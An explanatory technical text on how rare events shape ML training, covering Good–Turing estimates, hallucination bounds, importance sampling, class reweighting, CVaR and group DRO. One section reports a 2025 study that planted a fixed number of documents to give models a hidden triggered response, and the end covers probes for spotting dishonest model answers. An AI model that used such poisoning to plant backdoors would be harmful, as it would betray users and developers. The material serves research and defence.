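Suppose a birdwatcher records ten birds: four sparrows, three pigeons, a robin, a wren and an owl. Three of the ten birds belong to species seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next bird will be a new species is therefore 3/10.

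To see why this works, remove one of the ten records at random. The removed bird is new to the other nine exactly when its species appeared once, which has a probability of 3/10. More formally, let species i have probability pᵢ. As *Forking* (2026) shows in a short derivation, the expected number of species that appear exactly once in N + 1 draws is

Σ (N + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

Dividing by N + 1 gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, which is exactly the expected probability that a new draw belongs to a species absent from the first N.

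The estimate assumes independent draws, and *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* attributes the estimate's errors on word sequences to the clumpiness of real text. For instance, if every unusual surname occurred ten times in the one document that mentioned it, no surname would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero, even though the next document might well contain a new surname.

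### Once-seen facts and false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to prove a lower bound on how often a model makes plausible but false statements.

The analysis assumes that each question, such as one about a person's birthday, has one correct answer. Each answer is drawn at random and independently of the others, so a model can't infer a missing answer from the rest of the data. Each of the N training examples gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", and there is only one way to write each fact. The test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

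Let s be the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N, and let m be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above 1/m and how often those same answers occur in the true distribution.

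For birthdays m is 364, so 2/m is about 0.005. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. With 10,000 examples the third term alone is 0.90, which is larger than s, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The bound is about facts missing from the training data. It uses once-seen facts only to estimate how many are missing, and does not imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data and still makes false statements at about the rate the bound gives, because it has to guess at facts it hasn't seen. A real model that needs hundreds of exposures to learn a fact will also make errors on facts it has seen a few times.

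A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but if the training data always contain an answer, its δ is 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", so the theorem doesn't imply that a finished product must make false statements. The theorem also doesn't apply to facts that a model can infer from others.

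### When the count matters more than the proportion

A fixed number of documents about a rare case can remain just as effective when the dataset grows tenfold, even though they then make up a tenth of their former share. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in training data to teach models a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Roughly the same number of documents was enough for models of very different sizes, although the larger models trained on far more ordinary text.

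One likely reason is that the trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents. They were a tiny part of the dataset, but they supplied all the text that followed the trigger, so ordinary text did little to counteract them. Larger models also learn more from each exposure. But the result is hard to reconcile with a strict learnability threshold, because the same number of documents are further apart in a larger dataset.

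The number of examples matters less when rare and common examples compete. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, adding junk data made 100 exposures much less effective. The overall probability a model gives a token should also match the token's share of the text, however many times it appears. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that a few hundred examples will teach every rare behaviour, or that a harmful document is safe because it is a billionth of the dataset.

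### Privacy, compression and synthetic data

Anything that limits memorisation tends to harm rare cases first, and differential privacy is designed to limit it. In its strictest form, removing one training example may change the probability of any result of training by a factor of at most e^ε, where the engineer chooses ε. With k examples the factor is at most e^(kε). Suppose a network would give a rare case the right label with probability 0.1% if it had never seen one. With ε = 1, a single example can raise this to at most 0.27%, and it takes at least seven to get above 50%. Differentially private training therefore needs a minimum number of examples of any case that the rest of the data doesn't explain.

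Feldman cites an experiment in which differentially private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He also cites evidence that the additional errors are mostly on unusual examples.

Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025), in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, show that the damage can be uneven. They trained a linear model on 255 artificial classes of very different sizes, using the full dataset at every step. To make the training private, they clipped each example's gradient and added random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

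| Examples per class | Training accuracy, private gradient descent | Training accuracy, corrected private Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 128 | 0% | 47% |
| 8 | about 0.5% | 9.5% |

The correction subtracts the variance of the privacy noise from Adam's running average of the squared gradient, which the noise would otherwise dominate. Part of the gap arises because gradient descent learns rare classes slowly even without privacy. The inputs were also random, so the test measures only memorisation.

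Compressing a network can reduce the number of facts it stores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits left capacity at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but that using 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. They didn't measure which facts were lost. Nguyen and colleagues' models memorised sequences roughly in order of frequency, up to a rank proportional to the number of parameters, so a smaller model trained from scratch failed to memorise the rarest ones. Feldman's theory predicts that pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network, will also reduce accuracy most on rare subgroups, because accuracy on them depends on memorised examples.

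Repeated training on a model's own output loses rare items even if every model is perfect. Suppose that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly and generates a dataset of the same size for the next one. An item that appears k times in the data is then missing from the next dataset with probability e^(−k), and an arbitrary fact that disappears can't come back. If qₜ is the chance that an item seen once has vanished after t generations, then q₀ = 0 and

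qₜ₊₁ = exp(qₜ − 1).

For an item that appears k times, the chance is qₜᵏ.

| Appearances in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | 0.000003% |

This calculation assumes an idealised model. A real model also fails to learn many facts it sees only once, so it should lose them sooner. Adding the original data to every generation's training set keeps the rare items available, although the growing amount of synthetic text may still make them harder to learn.

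## Can rare cases be sampled more often without changing the objective?

An engineer can draw rare examples more often than they occur and still train on the same expected loss by giving each one less weight. This technique, importance sampling, can make rare events far easier to learn from, but only if the engineer already has a way to find or produce them.

Write p(x) for the probability of example x in the data and q(x) for the probability with which the engineer draws it. Importance sampling multiplies the gradient of each drawn example by the weight p(x)/q(x). The average is then

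Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) ∇ℓ(w; x) = Σ p(x) ∇ℓ(w; x) = ∇R(w).

Since q(x) cancels, every choice of q gives the same average, as long as q(x) is positive for every possible example with a non-zero gradient. The choice of q affects only the variance.

Suppose an event has probability 10⁻⁴, and the gradient for some parameter is −20,000 on examples with the event and +1 on all others. If an engineer takes half of the draws from each group, the weights are 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 for examples with the event and 0.9999/0.5 ≈ 2 for the others.

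| | Ordinary sampling | Event sampled half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of an example with the event | −20,000 | −4 |
| Contribution of any other example | +1 | +2 |
| Mean | −1.0001 | −1.0001 |
| Variance | 40,000 | 9 |

Importance sampling reduces the variance by a factor of about 4,400, so one draw from the new distribution is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary draws. It also prevents clipping at 10 from reversing the gradient, because no contribution is larger than 4.

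### The best distribution to sample from

The mean is fixed, so the variance is smallest when the average squared length of the weighted gradient is smallest. An average of squares is never below the square of the average, which gives

E_q[(p/q)²‖∇ℓ‖²] ≥ (E_q[(p/q)‖∇ℓ‖])² = (Σ p(x)‖∇ℓ(w; x)‖)².

The right-hand side doesn't depend on q. The two sides are equal when p(x)‖∇ℓ(w; x)‖/q(x) is the same for every example, so the best choice is

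q(x) ∝ p(x)‖∇ℓ(w; x)‖.

In the example above, this formula assigns two thirds of the draws to the event and reduces the variance to 8. Assigning half of the draws to the event gave a variance of 9, so a rough guess can be almost as good as the optimum.

If examples with the event have no larger gradients than the others, the best q is p. Taking half of the draws from such an event would double the variance from the common examples and gain almost nothing. Importance sampling is therefore more useful for events with a huge loss and gradient than for ordinary rare tokens. It also leaves the average SGD step unchanged, so the model learns a rare token more smoothly but no faster on average. Adam may benefit more, because its bias against rare tokens comes from the long gaps between their appearances.

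The optimal q can't be used directly in ordinary training because it requires the length of the gradient on every example. Mini-batches are meant to avoid that computation, and the lengths change after each step.

### When q misses part of the event

The main danger of importance sampling is that a poorly chosen sampling distribution q can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input X is above 4 or below −4, which has a total probability of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer knows only about the failures above 4, so she draws X from a normal distribution centred on 4.

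With 10,000 draws, the estimate will almost certainly be close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with a reported error of about 2%. A draw below −4 has a probability of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ under the new distribution, so the engineer would need more than a quadrillion draws, on average, to get one. Its weight would be at least 26 billion, which would raise the estimated probability to more than two million, and the estimator is unbiased only because its expected value includes these rare, absurdly large estimates.

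The missed failures can also be more likely than the sampled ones. If the lower failures start at −3 instead of −4, the estimate stays the same, but the true probability is 44 times the estimate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* proves that, for two-sided events of this kind, the estimate is too low and its measured error is small unless the number of draws grows exponentially. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* describes the same problem for an event with four equally likely causes, where sampling around one of them gives a quarter of the true probability.

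Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain that with too few draws, such an estimator either misses the event entirely or converges on the probability of a smaller event contained in it. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the relative entropy, which measures how far the sampling distribution q is from the way the event occurs. They warn that the variance among the draws is a poor check, because it can look acceptable before the sampler has reached the most likely form of the event.

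One precaution is to keep drawing some examples from p. If half of the draws come from p, no weight can exceed 2. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that this method, called defensive importance sampling, bounds the variance. But the method doesn't find the missing failures any sooner than ordinary sampling would. In the example with failures above 4 or below −4, about 85% of experiments with 10,000 draws would still contain no failure below −4.

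The better remedy is to sample from a mixture that covers every part of the event, which works very well when the engineer knows all the parts. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes a problem with 326 normally distributed inputs, in which the event occurred if the inputs breached any of 5,772 known linear limits. 10,000 samples were enough to estimate the event's probability, which was about 10⁻²².

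### Stratified batches and gradient norms

Early attempts to apply these ideas to training changed how examples were drawn from an existing dataset. In *Accelerating Minibatch Stochastic Gradient Descent using Stratified Sampling*, Zhao and Zhang (2014) divided the data into clusters of similar examples and drew a fixed number at random from each. If cluster i contains nᵢ of the n examples and bᵢ are drawn from it, weighting each drawn example by nᵢ/(n bᵢ) keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

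Suppose 100 of a million examples form a rare cluster. An ordinary batch of 1,000 contains 0.1 of them on average. A stratified batch can reserve one place for the cluster and, to keep the objective unchanged, give the example in that place a tenth of the weight it would have in an ordinary batch. The cluster then contributes to every step instead of about one in ten.

The best number of places for a cluster is proportional to nᵢ times the standard deviation of its gradients. Finding the best clusters would require computing every example's gradient and reclustering at every step. Zhao and Zhang called this impractical and instead clustered the inputs of each class once, before training. Their method helps with a rare event only if its examples have a distinctive label or similar inputs.

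Reducing gradient noise doesn't necessarily help rare cases. In *Accelerating Minibatch Stochastic Gradient Descent using Typicality Sampling*, Peng, Li and Wang (2019) gave typical examples 80% of the places in each batch and didn't reweight the examples to correct for this. If half of the dataset counts as typical, each remaining example has only 40% of the influence it would have under uniform sampling.

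Katharopoulos and Fleuret's 2018 paper, *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, made gradient-norm sampling practical for deep networks by replacing the exact length of each example's gradient with an upper bound based on the gradient at the network's last layer. Computing the bound takes a forward pass but no backward pass. In their main experiments, they drew 640 random images, computed the bound for each, and chose 128 with probabilities proportional to the bound. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, each of these steps takes about 2.7 times as much as an ordinary one. The method therefore uses ordinary sampling until the estimated benefit is large enough to justify the extra computation.

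With equal training time, the method reduced test error from 8.7% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 34% to 32% on CIFAR-100. It helped more when adapting a pretrained network to recognise indoor scenes, where half an hour of training gave an error of 28.1% instead of 33.7%. Choosing examples by their loss, which is more common and takes less computation, increased the variance early in training and slowed learning in one experiment. Methods that reduce variance by correcting each gradient with occasional gradients computed on much more data did worse than SGD with momentum.

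These gains come mostly from skipping easy examples. An event with probability 10⁻⁴ appears in 6.2% of random sets of 640 images and 1.3% of ordinary batches of 128. The method can therefore make such an event appear in about five times as many batches, but the event would still make up far less than half of all draws.

*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) points out that earlier methods counted training steps and didn't account for some examples taking longer to process than others. Its method chooses examples by weighing the size of their gradients against their processing time.

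### Active importance sampling in physics

In some scientific problems, a computer generates the training examples because there is no dataset. Ordinary sampling may then fail completely, but the engineer has much more freedom to choose a better q. *Active Importance Sampling for Variational Objectives Dominated by Rare Events* (Rotskoff, Mitchell and Vanden-Eijnden, 2020) studies systems that very rarely move between two stable states, A and B. A typical example is a molecule with two stable shapes.

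They trained a network to compute the committor f(x), the probability that a system in configuration x will reach B before A. It is 0 in A and 1 in B, and among all such functions it minimises

∫ ‖∇f(x)‖² p(x) dx, where p(x) ∝ e^(−V(x)/kT).

Here V(x) is the energy of configuration x and kT is the typical size of thermal fluctuations. To get from A to B, the system must cross an energy barrier, where configurations are very unlikely.

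In one dimension, the slope of the exact solution is proportional to e^(V/kT). The contribution to the loss is the squared slope times p(x), which is also proportional to e^(V/kT). If the barrier is 8kT high, a configuration at the top is about 1/3,000 as likely as one at the bottom but contributes about 3,000 times as much to the loss. A steep rise in f adds nothing to the measured loss if it falls between the samples, and a network can exploit this. In a one-dimensional test with this barrier, the standard deviation of the loss on a single sample was about 60 times the expected loss at the best solution, so measuring the loss to within 10% would take about 360,000 independent samples.

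Rotskoff and colleagues considered sampling directly from the optimal q. Standard simulation methods can do this without knowing the constant that makes q sum to 1, and the learning rate can absorb that constant in the update. But the optimal q may have several separate peaks, and a simulation can get stuck in one of them. They therefore used the network's current estimate of f to guide the sampling:

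1. Divide the range of f from 0 to 1 into overlapping windows, and run a separate simulation that favours configurations in each window. Some simulations then stay near the barrier.
2. Occasionally propose swapping the configurations of neighbouring windows, so that none of the simulations gets stuck.
3. Estimate each window's true probability, and use it to weight the gradients from that window.
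4. Take an SGD step, then redraw the windows using the new f.

The third step relies on the overlaps. Suppose samples from one window belong 1% to a second window, and samples from the second belong 10% to the first. Their probabilities w₁ and w₂ must satisfy 0.01w₁ = 0.1w₂, so the first window is ten times as likely. A chain of such ratios can give the probability of a very rare window without the need to wait for an ordinary simulation to reach it.

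They also argued that importance sampling improves generalisation, by which they meant a lower expected loss after training. Near a minimum, with a small learning rate η and fresh batches of B examples, SGD keeps fluctuating and its expected loss stays above the minimum by about

ηS/(4B),

where S is the variance of the gradient on a single example, summed over all parameters. Halving S therefore has the same effect as doubling the batch size. The proof assumes that the batches are large and that training has already settled near a good minimum. It therefore doesn't cover the case in which importance sampling should matter most, where ordinary batches almost never contain the event.

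The experiments do cover that case. The first used a standard two-dimensional test problem, the Müller–Brown potential. The network had 100 hidden units and trained for 1,000 steps, with 50 samples from each of ten windows per step. A control run used the same total of 500,000 samples, but took them from one ordinary simulation and spread them over 10,000 steps. To check the results, the researchers ran simulations from 100 configurations at each of several predicted values of f. The share that reached B first was close to the prediction with importance sampling, but the predictions were badly wrong without it.

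The second experiment had 144 dimensions, one for each point of a 12 × 12 grid. After 5,000 training steps with 12 windows, the network found the hourglass-shaped transition that physicists expected. This is weaker evidence because the test compared the transition's shape with known results and did not measure the accuracy of f.

Rotskoff and colleagues did not thoroughly test systems with several routes between A and B. The failure described earlier could occur in such systems, because windows based on the network's own estimate may lead every simulation along the route the network has already learned.

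### Rare states in chemical reactions

A network that generates its own training examples may never produce the rare ones. In *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how the probabilities of different molecule counts change over time. At each time step, the network learned from counts sampled from its own current distribution. If it wrongly gave some counts almost no probability, they would almost never be sampled, so training couldn't correct the mistake.

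They tested this on the Schlögl model, a reaction in which the number of molecules tends to be either high or low. When the reaction started from a high count, ordinary sampling missed the small probability of reaching the low state. In a version with two connected sites, three changes to the sampling each recovered this probability. The first drew some of the examples uniformly from all possible configurations, the second spread the draws to nearby molecule counts, and the third flattened the network's distribution by raising its probabilities to a power below 1. The second and third used importance weights, but the first did not, so it changed the objective slightly. The researchers limited this effect by keeping the uniform draws to between 5% and 15% of the batch.

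For larger systems they used the uniform draws. With eight sites, they estimated the probability that every site is in the low state at about 4.75 × 10⁻⁶ by extrapolating from simulations of two and three sites. Only about 1.6 in a million uniform draws land in that region, so the extra examples rarely included the event itself. They probably helped mostly by including configurations in which some sites were low.

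The network was about as accurate as an optimised conventional simulation that ran for a similar time on different hardware, but its accuracy depended on the training settings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can miss rare states when it samples only from itself, but it doesn't show that the neural method is better than conventional simulation.

### Finding the rare cases first

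All these methods need a way to generate rare cases or to recognise them before training on them. In the physics problems, a computer can calculate the energy of any configuration, including one that would almost never occur naturally. The problem is even easier in *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026), where a trained diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise, supplies the gradients for another task. The importance sampling applies to the noise level, a single number that the engineer can set directly.

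To sample rare examples more often from a collection of web pages, an engineer first has to find them. A label or a reliable classifier makes this possible, but finding one example of a one-in-a-million event still requires checking about a million pages on average. The search is worthwhile if checking a page takes much less compute than training on it, or if the engineer can reuse the results many times.

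Drawing the same examples more often also doesn't add information. A dataset of 100,000 examples contains an event of probability 10⁻⁴ about ten times. If those ten examples fill half of each batch of 1,000, each appears about 50 times per step. The network may memorise them without learning to handle new cases, and importance weights can't correct for this.

Writing artificial examples of a rare event avoids repeating the same few real ones, but setting their weights still requires knowing how common the event is. If its true probability is 10⁻⁶ and the engineer assumes 10⁻⁵, training will give the event ten times its proper influence. Engineers can't write examples of an event that nobody has thought of, or assign it a probability.

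## Should training minimise something other than the average loss?

Minimising the average loss makes sense if the loss measures how bad each error is, and if every kind of example is as common in use as in training. When either condition fails, an engineer may want an objective that gives rare or badly handled cases more weight. Unlike importance weights, the methods below change the objective.

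The simplest method multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its class. For an event of probability p that adds L to the loss, a weight of w changes the objective from ℓ₀ + pL to ℓ₀ + wpL. Engineers often set the weights to the inverse of the class frequencies, so that all classes have the same total weight. If two classes make up 99% and 1% of the data, each rare example counts 99 times as much as a common one.

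### Focal loss

Class weights don't distinguish between easy and hard examples of the same class. This matters in object detection, where a network may check 100,000 locations in an image and find only background at almost all of them. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, proposed the loss

−(1 − q)^γ ln q,

where q is the probability the network gives the correct class. With γ = 2, the value they found best, the loss is 100 times smaller than usual at q = 0.9, but at most four times smaller when q is 0.5 or less.

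Suppose a detector gives the correct class a probability q of 0.99 at each of 100,000 background locations in an image, and 0.1 at each of ten objects. Under the ordinary loss, the background contributes 1,005, or 98% of the total, and the objects contribute 23. Under focal loss, the contributions are 0.1 and 18.7, and the background's share falls to 0.5%. Lin and colleagues' detector, trained with focal loss, beat the best published single models of the time.

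Focal loss is less suited to data with many rare classes. It uses the same γ for all of them, and *Equalized Focal Loss for Dense Long-Tailed Object Detection* (2022) reports that it therefore fails to correct the imbalance between common and rare categories. Focal loss also distorts probabilities. If 1% of cases that look the same contain an object, the ordinary loss is lowest when the network predicts 1%, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when it predicts about 15%. This may be harmless for ranking locations, but it would be a serious error in a risk estimate.

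### Logit adjustment

If 99% of examples belong to one class and 1% to another, a classifier that always predicts the common class is wrong only 1% of the time. Its balanced error, the average of the error rates on each class, is 50%. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) aims to minimise the balanced error by shifting the scores, or logits, that the network gives each class.

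Write πᵧ for the frequency of class y. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x) ∝ πᵧ P(x | y).

If all classes were equally common, πᵧ would drop out, so the balanced probability is

P_bal(y | x) ∝ P(y | x)/πᵧ.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

adjusted score = score − ln πᵧ.

In the example, the rare class gains −ln 0.01 = 4.61 and the common class gains −ln 0.99 = 0.01. The relative shift is ln 99, or about 4.6. The classifier now predicts the rare class whenever its original probability is above 1%, instead of 50%.

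This adjustment can raise an input's probability of being rare from 5% to 84%, although 19 out of 20 such inputs are common. Labelling them all as rare makes sense only if missing a rare case is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is c times as bad, the classifier should choose the rare class when c × P(rare | x) is above P(common | x). This is a shift of ln c. Minimising the balanced error amounts to setting c = 99. An engineer who knows c and has a model with accurate probabilities can apply the right shift without retraining.

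Menon and colleagues also tried adding ln πᵧ to the scores inside the training loss but not when the network makes predictions. The table shows the balanced error on four image datasets with imbalanced classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Shift applied after training | Shift inside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
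| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

Most of the improvement is available after training, so it doesn't require the network to learn anything new about rare classes.

The right shift depends on the probabilities the network learned, which may not match the class frequencies. On CIFAR-10, tuning the size of the shift reduced the error from 22.6% to 19.1%. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead uses the frequencies implied by the model's predictions, which improved the accuracy of several existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The derivation also assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of training examples may not represent a rare class well, a problem that shifting the scores cannot fix.

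Engineers can also overcorrect for class imbalance. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with sampling all classes equally often, which corrects for it twice. Accuracy on the rarest classes of CIFAR-100 rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

### Why class weights fade

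Class weights can lose their effect if training continues long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the results for most weights were indistinguishable from those without weights. By then, networks trained with different weights disagreed on individual labels only about as much as networks trained with different random seeds.

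This happens because the networks can fit every training example. When the loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 256 changes very little.

A small example shows how the effect disappears. Take one rare example at x = 1 and one common example at x = −1, and let the classifier answer "rare" when ax + b is positive. Its margins, which measure how far each example is on the correct side, are m₁ = a + b for the rare example and m₂ = a − b for the common one. For large margins, the usual cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), so with a weight of w on the rare example the total is about

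we^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂).

Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. For small steps and large t, gradient descent gives

m₁ ≈ ln(2wt) and m₂ ≈ ln(2t).

The weight adds a fixed ln w to the rare example's margin, while both margins keep growing. The boundary between the two answers is at

x = −b/a = −ln w/(2 ln(2t) + ln w).

Without weights the boundary is at zero, halfway between the examples. With w = 99 it is at −0.30 when t = 100 and −0.14 when t is a million, and it tends to zero as t grows.

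Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained this fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent moves towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of three is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't move that boundary. Removing examples can move it, which may be why Byrd and Lipton found that discarding part of a class had a lasting effect but weighting did not.

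Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect of class weights with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Stopping early also preserved the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, helped, though they couldn't explain why. However, the real strength of a class weight then depends on an apparently unrelated setting.

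*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exponential tail of the loss with a power of the margin, such as 1/m. In the example above, the margins then grow as (6wt)^(1/3) and (6t)^(1/3). Their ratio stays at w^(1/3), so for w = 99 the boundary stays at −0.64 however long training lasts. On images of cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1, and on photographs of faces, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. It was about as accurate as logit adjustment on the cats and dogs.

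Putting the logit adjustment shift inside the loss doesn't avoid the fading. When the margin m is large, subtracting ln w from it is equivalent to multiplying the loss by w, because e^(−(m − ln w)) = w·e^(−m).

The fading effect of class weights is a problem mainly for small datasets and long training. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while such fine-tuning normally takes three or four. A large language model in pretraining uses most of its text about once, and its loss never gets close to zero because the next word is often unpredictable, so class weights should keep their effect.

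### Minimising the worst losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the largest loss. Unlike class weights, it doesn't require anyone to identify rare or difficult examples in advance.

Suppose the loss is normally 2, and an event with probability 0.001 adds 100 to it. The average loss is 2.1. The worst 1% consists of the event and nine times as many ordinary examples, so CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.1 × 102 + 0.9 × 2 = 12. The event adds 0.1 to the average and 10 to CVaR. If an event causes the highest losses and has probability below α, its contribution to CVaR is 1/α times its contribution to the average.

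CVaR is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst average loss over a set 𝒬 of possible distributions:

minimise over w: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(w; x)].

For CVaR, 𝒬 contains every distribution in which no example is more than 1/α times as likely as in the data. The distribution in 𝒬 with the highest average loss puts all its probability on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses.

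Mini-batches make CVaR hard to estimate. With α = 0.01 and B = 32, a batch contains 0.32 tail examples on average, and 72% of batches contain none. The plug-in estimate is the CVaR of the batch itself. Since 1% of 32 examples is less than one example, this estimate is the largest loss in the batch, as it would be for any α below 1/32.

If the loss is 1 on the worst 1% of examples and 0 on the rest, the true CVaR is 1. The plug-in estimate is 1 only when the batch contains a tail example, so its average is 0.28. Taking more batches doesn't help, because the average itself is wrong. The bias always has the same sign, which follows from another way of writing CVaR:

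CVaR = min over c of {c + E[max(ℓ − c, 0)]/α}.

Lam and Meesena minimised an expression of this form in the experiment described earlier. The plug-in estimate uses the c that minimises the expression for each batch separately, and the average of these minima can't be higher than the minimum of the average.

In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020), the bias is at most a constant times

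M × min(1, 1/√(αB)),

where M is the largest possible loss. For αB = 0.32 the minimum is 1, so the bound says only that the bias is no larger than the loss itself. If losses rise smoothly from typical to extreme values, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/B. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the true CVaR is 0.995 and the average plug-in estimate with B = 32 is 0.970.

Levy and colleagues' remedy is multilevel Monte Carlo, which mixes many small batches with a few large ones. The expected plug-in gradient for a large batch equals the one for a small batch plus a series of corrections, one for each doubling of the batch size:

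1. Compute the gradient on a small batch.
2. Choose one of the doublings at random, with larger ones less likely.
3. Estimate the correction for that doubling by comparing the gradient on the doubled batch with the average gradient on its two halves.
4. Divide the correction by the probability of choosing it, and add it to the first gradient.

With batches between 32 and 32,768 examples, this uses 352 examples per step on average but has the same expected gradient as always using 32,768. In the example with losses of 0 and 1, the average estimate from batches of 32,768 is only about 2% too low.

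Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using handwritten and typed digits and ImageNet. Multilevel Monte Carlo removed the bias but added so much variance that it converged much more slowly. Plug-in batches larger than about ten usually gave nearly the right solution, even though their estimates of the objective were biased. Batches of 50 to 5,000 needed 9 to 36 times less computation than using all the data at every step.

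That is reassuring about moderately rare cases, but we can infer little from it about deep networks or about losses with a sudden jump, where the bias is worst.

### Protecting the worst group

The set 𝒬 for CVaR includes some very unlikely distributions, such as one made up entirely of unrelated difficult examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a narrower set. They divided the data into known groups and minimised the average loss of the worst group,

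max over g of E[ℓ(w; x) | group g].

This method, group DRO, protects against any change in the mix of groups. The algorithm gives each group a weight, raises that weight when the group's loss is high, and multiplies the group's gradients by it.

They tested it on three tasks with misleading patterns. In the first dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The second task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men make up 0.9% of the data. The third was to decide whether two sentences agree, where the word "never" is a common but unreliable sign of contradiction.

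With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group for hair colour, and group DRO hardly helped on sentences. As with fading weights, this is because the networks fitted nearly every training example, so even the worst group had a training loss near zero. Group DRO worked much better with early stopping or an L2 penalty up to 10,000 times the usual strength. The next table gives test accuracies from a broader search over these settings. "Equal sampling" means drawing from every group equally often.

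| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Birds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Sentences | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling is simpler and achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks. It failed on sentences, apparently because the network fitted the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO adjusts its weights during training, so it can reduce the weight of a group that is rare but easy.

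### Training a probe on one to ten examples

Engineers who want to detect misbehaviour in a language model have especially few examples of it. One way to detect it is with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied how to train a probe with thousands of normal examples and only a few bad ones. An engineer with three bad examples could balance the classes by keeping only three normal examples, or could keep all the normal ones.

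They compared the two options on spam detection, with 1,750 normal emails, and on detecting dishonest answers, with 340 honest ones. The table shows how much keeping all the normal examples improved the average results of the five best probes. AUC again measures how well a probe ranks bad examples above normal ones, and recall is the share of bad examples it catches when it wrongly flags 1% of normal ones.

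| Task | Bad examples | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
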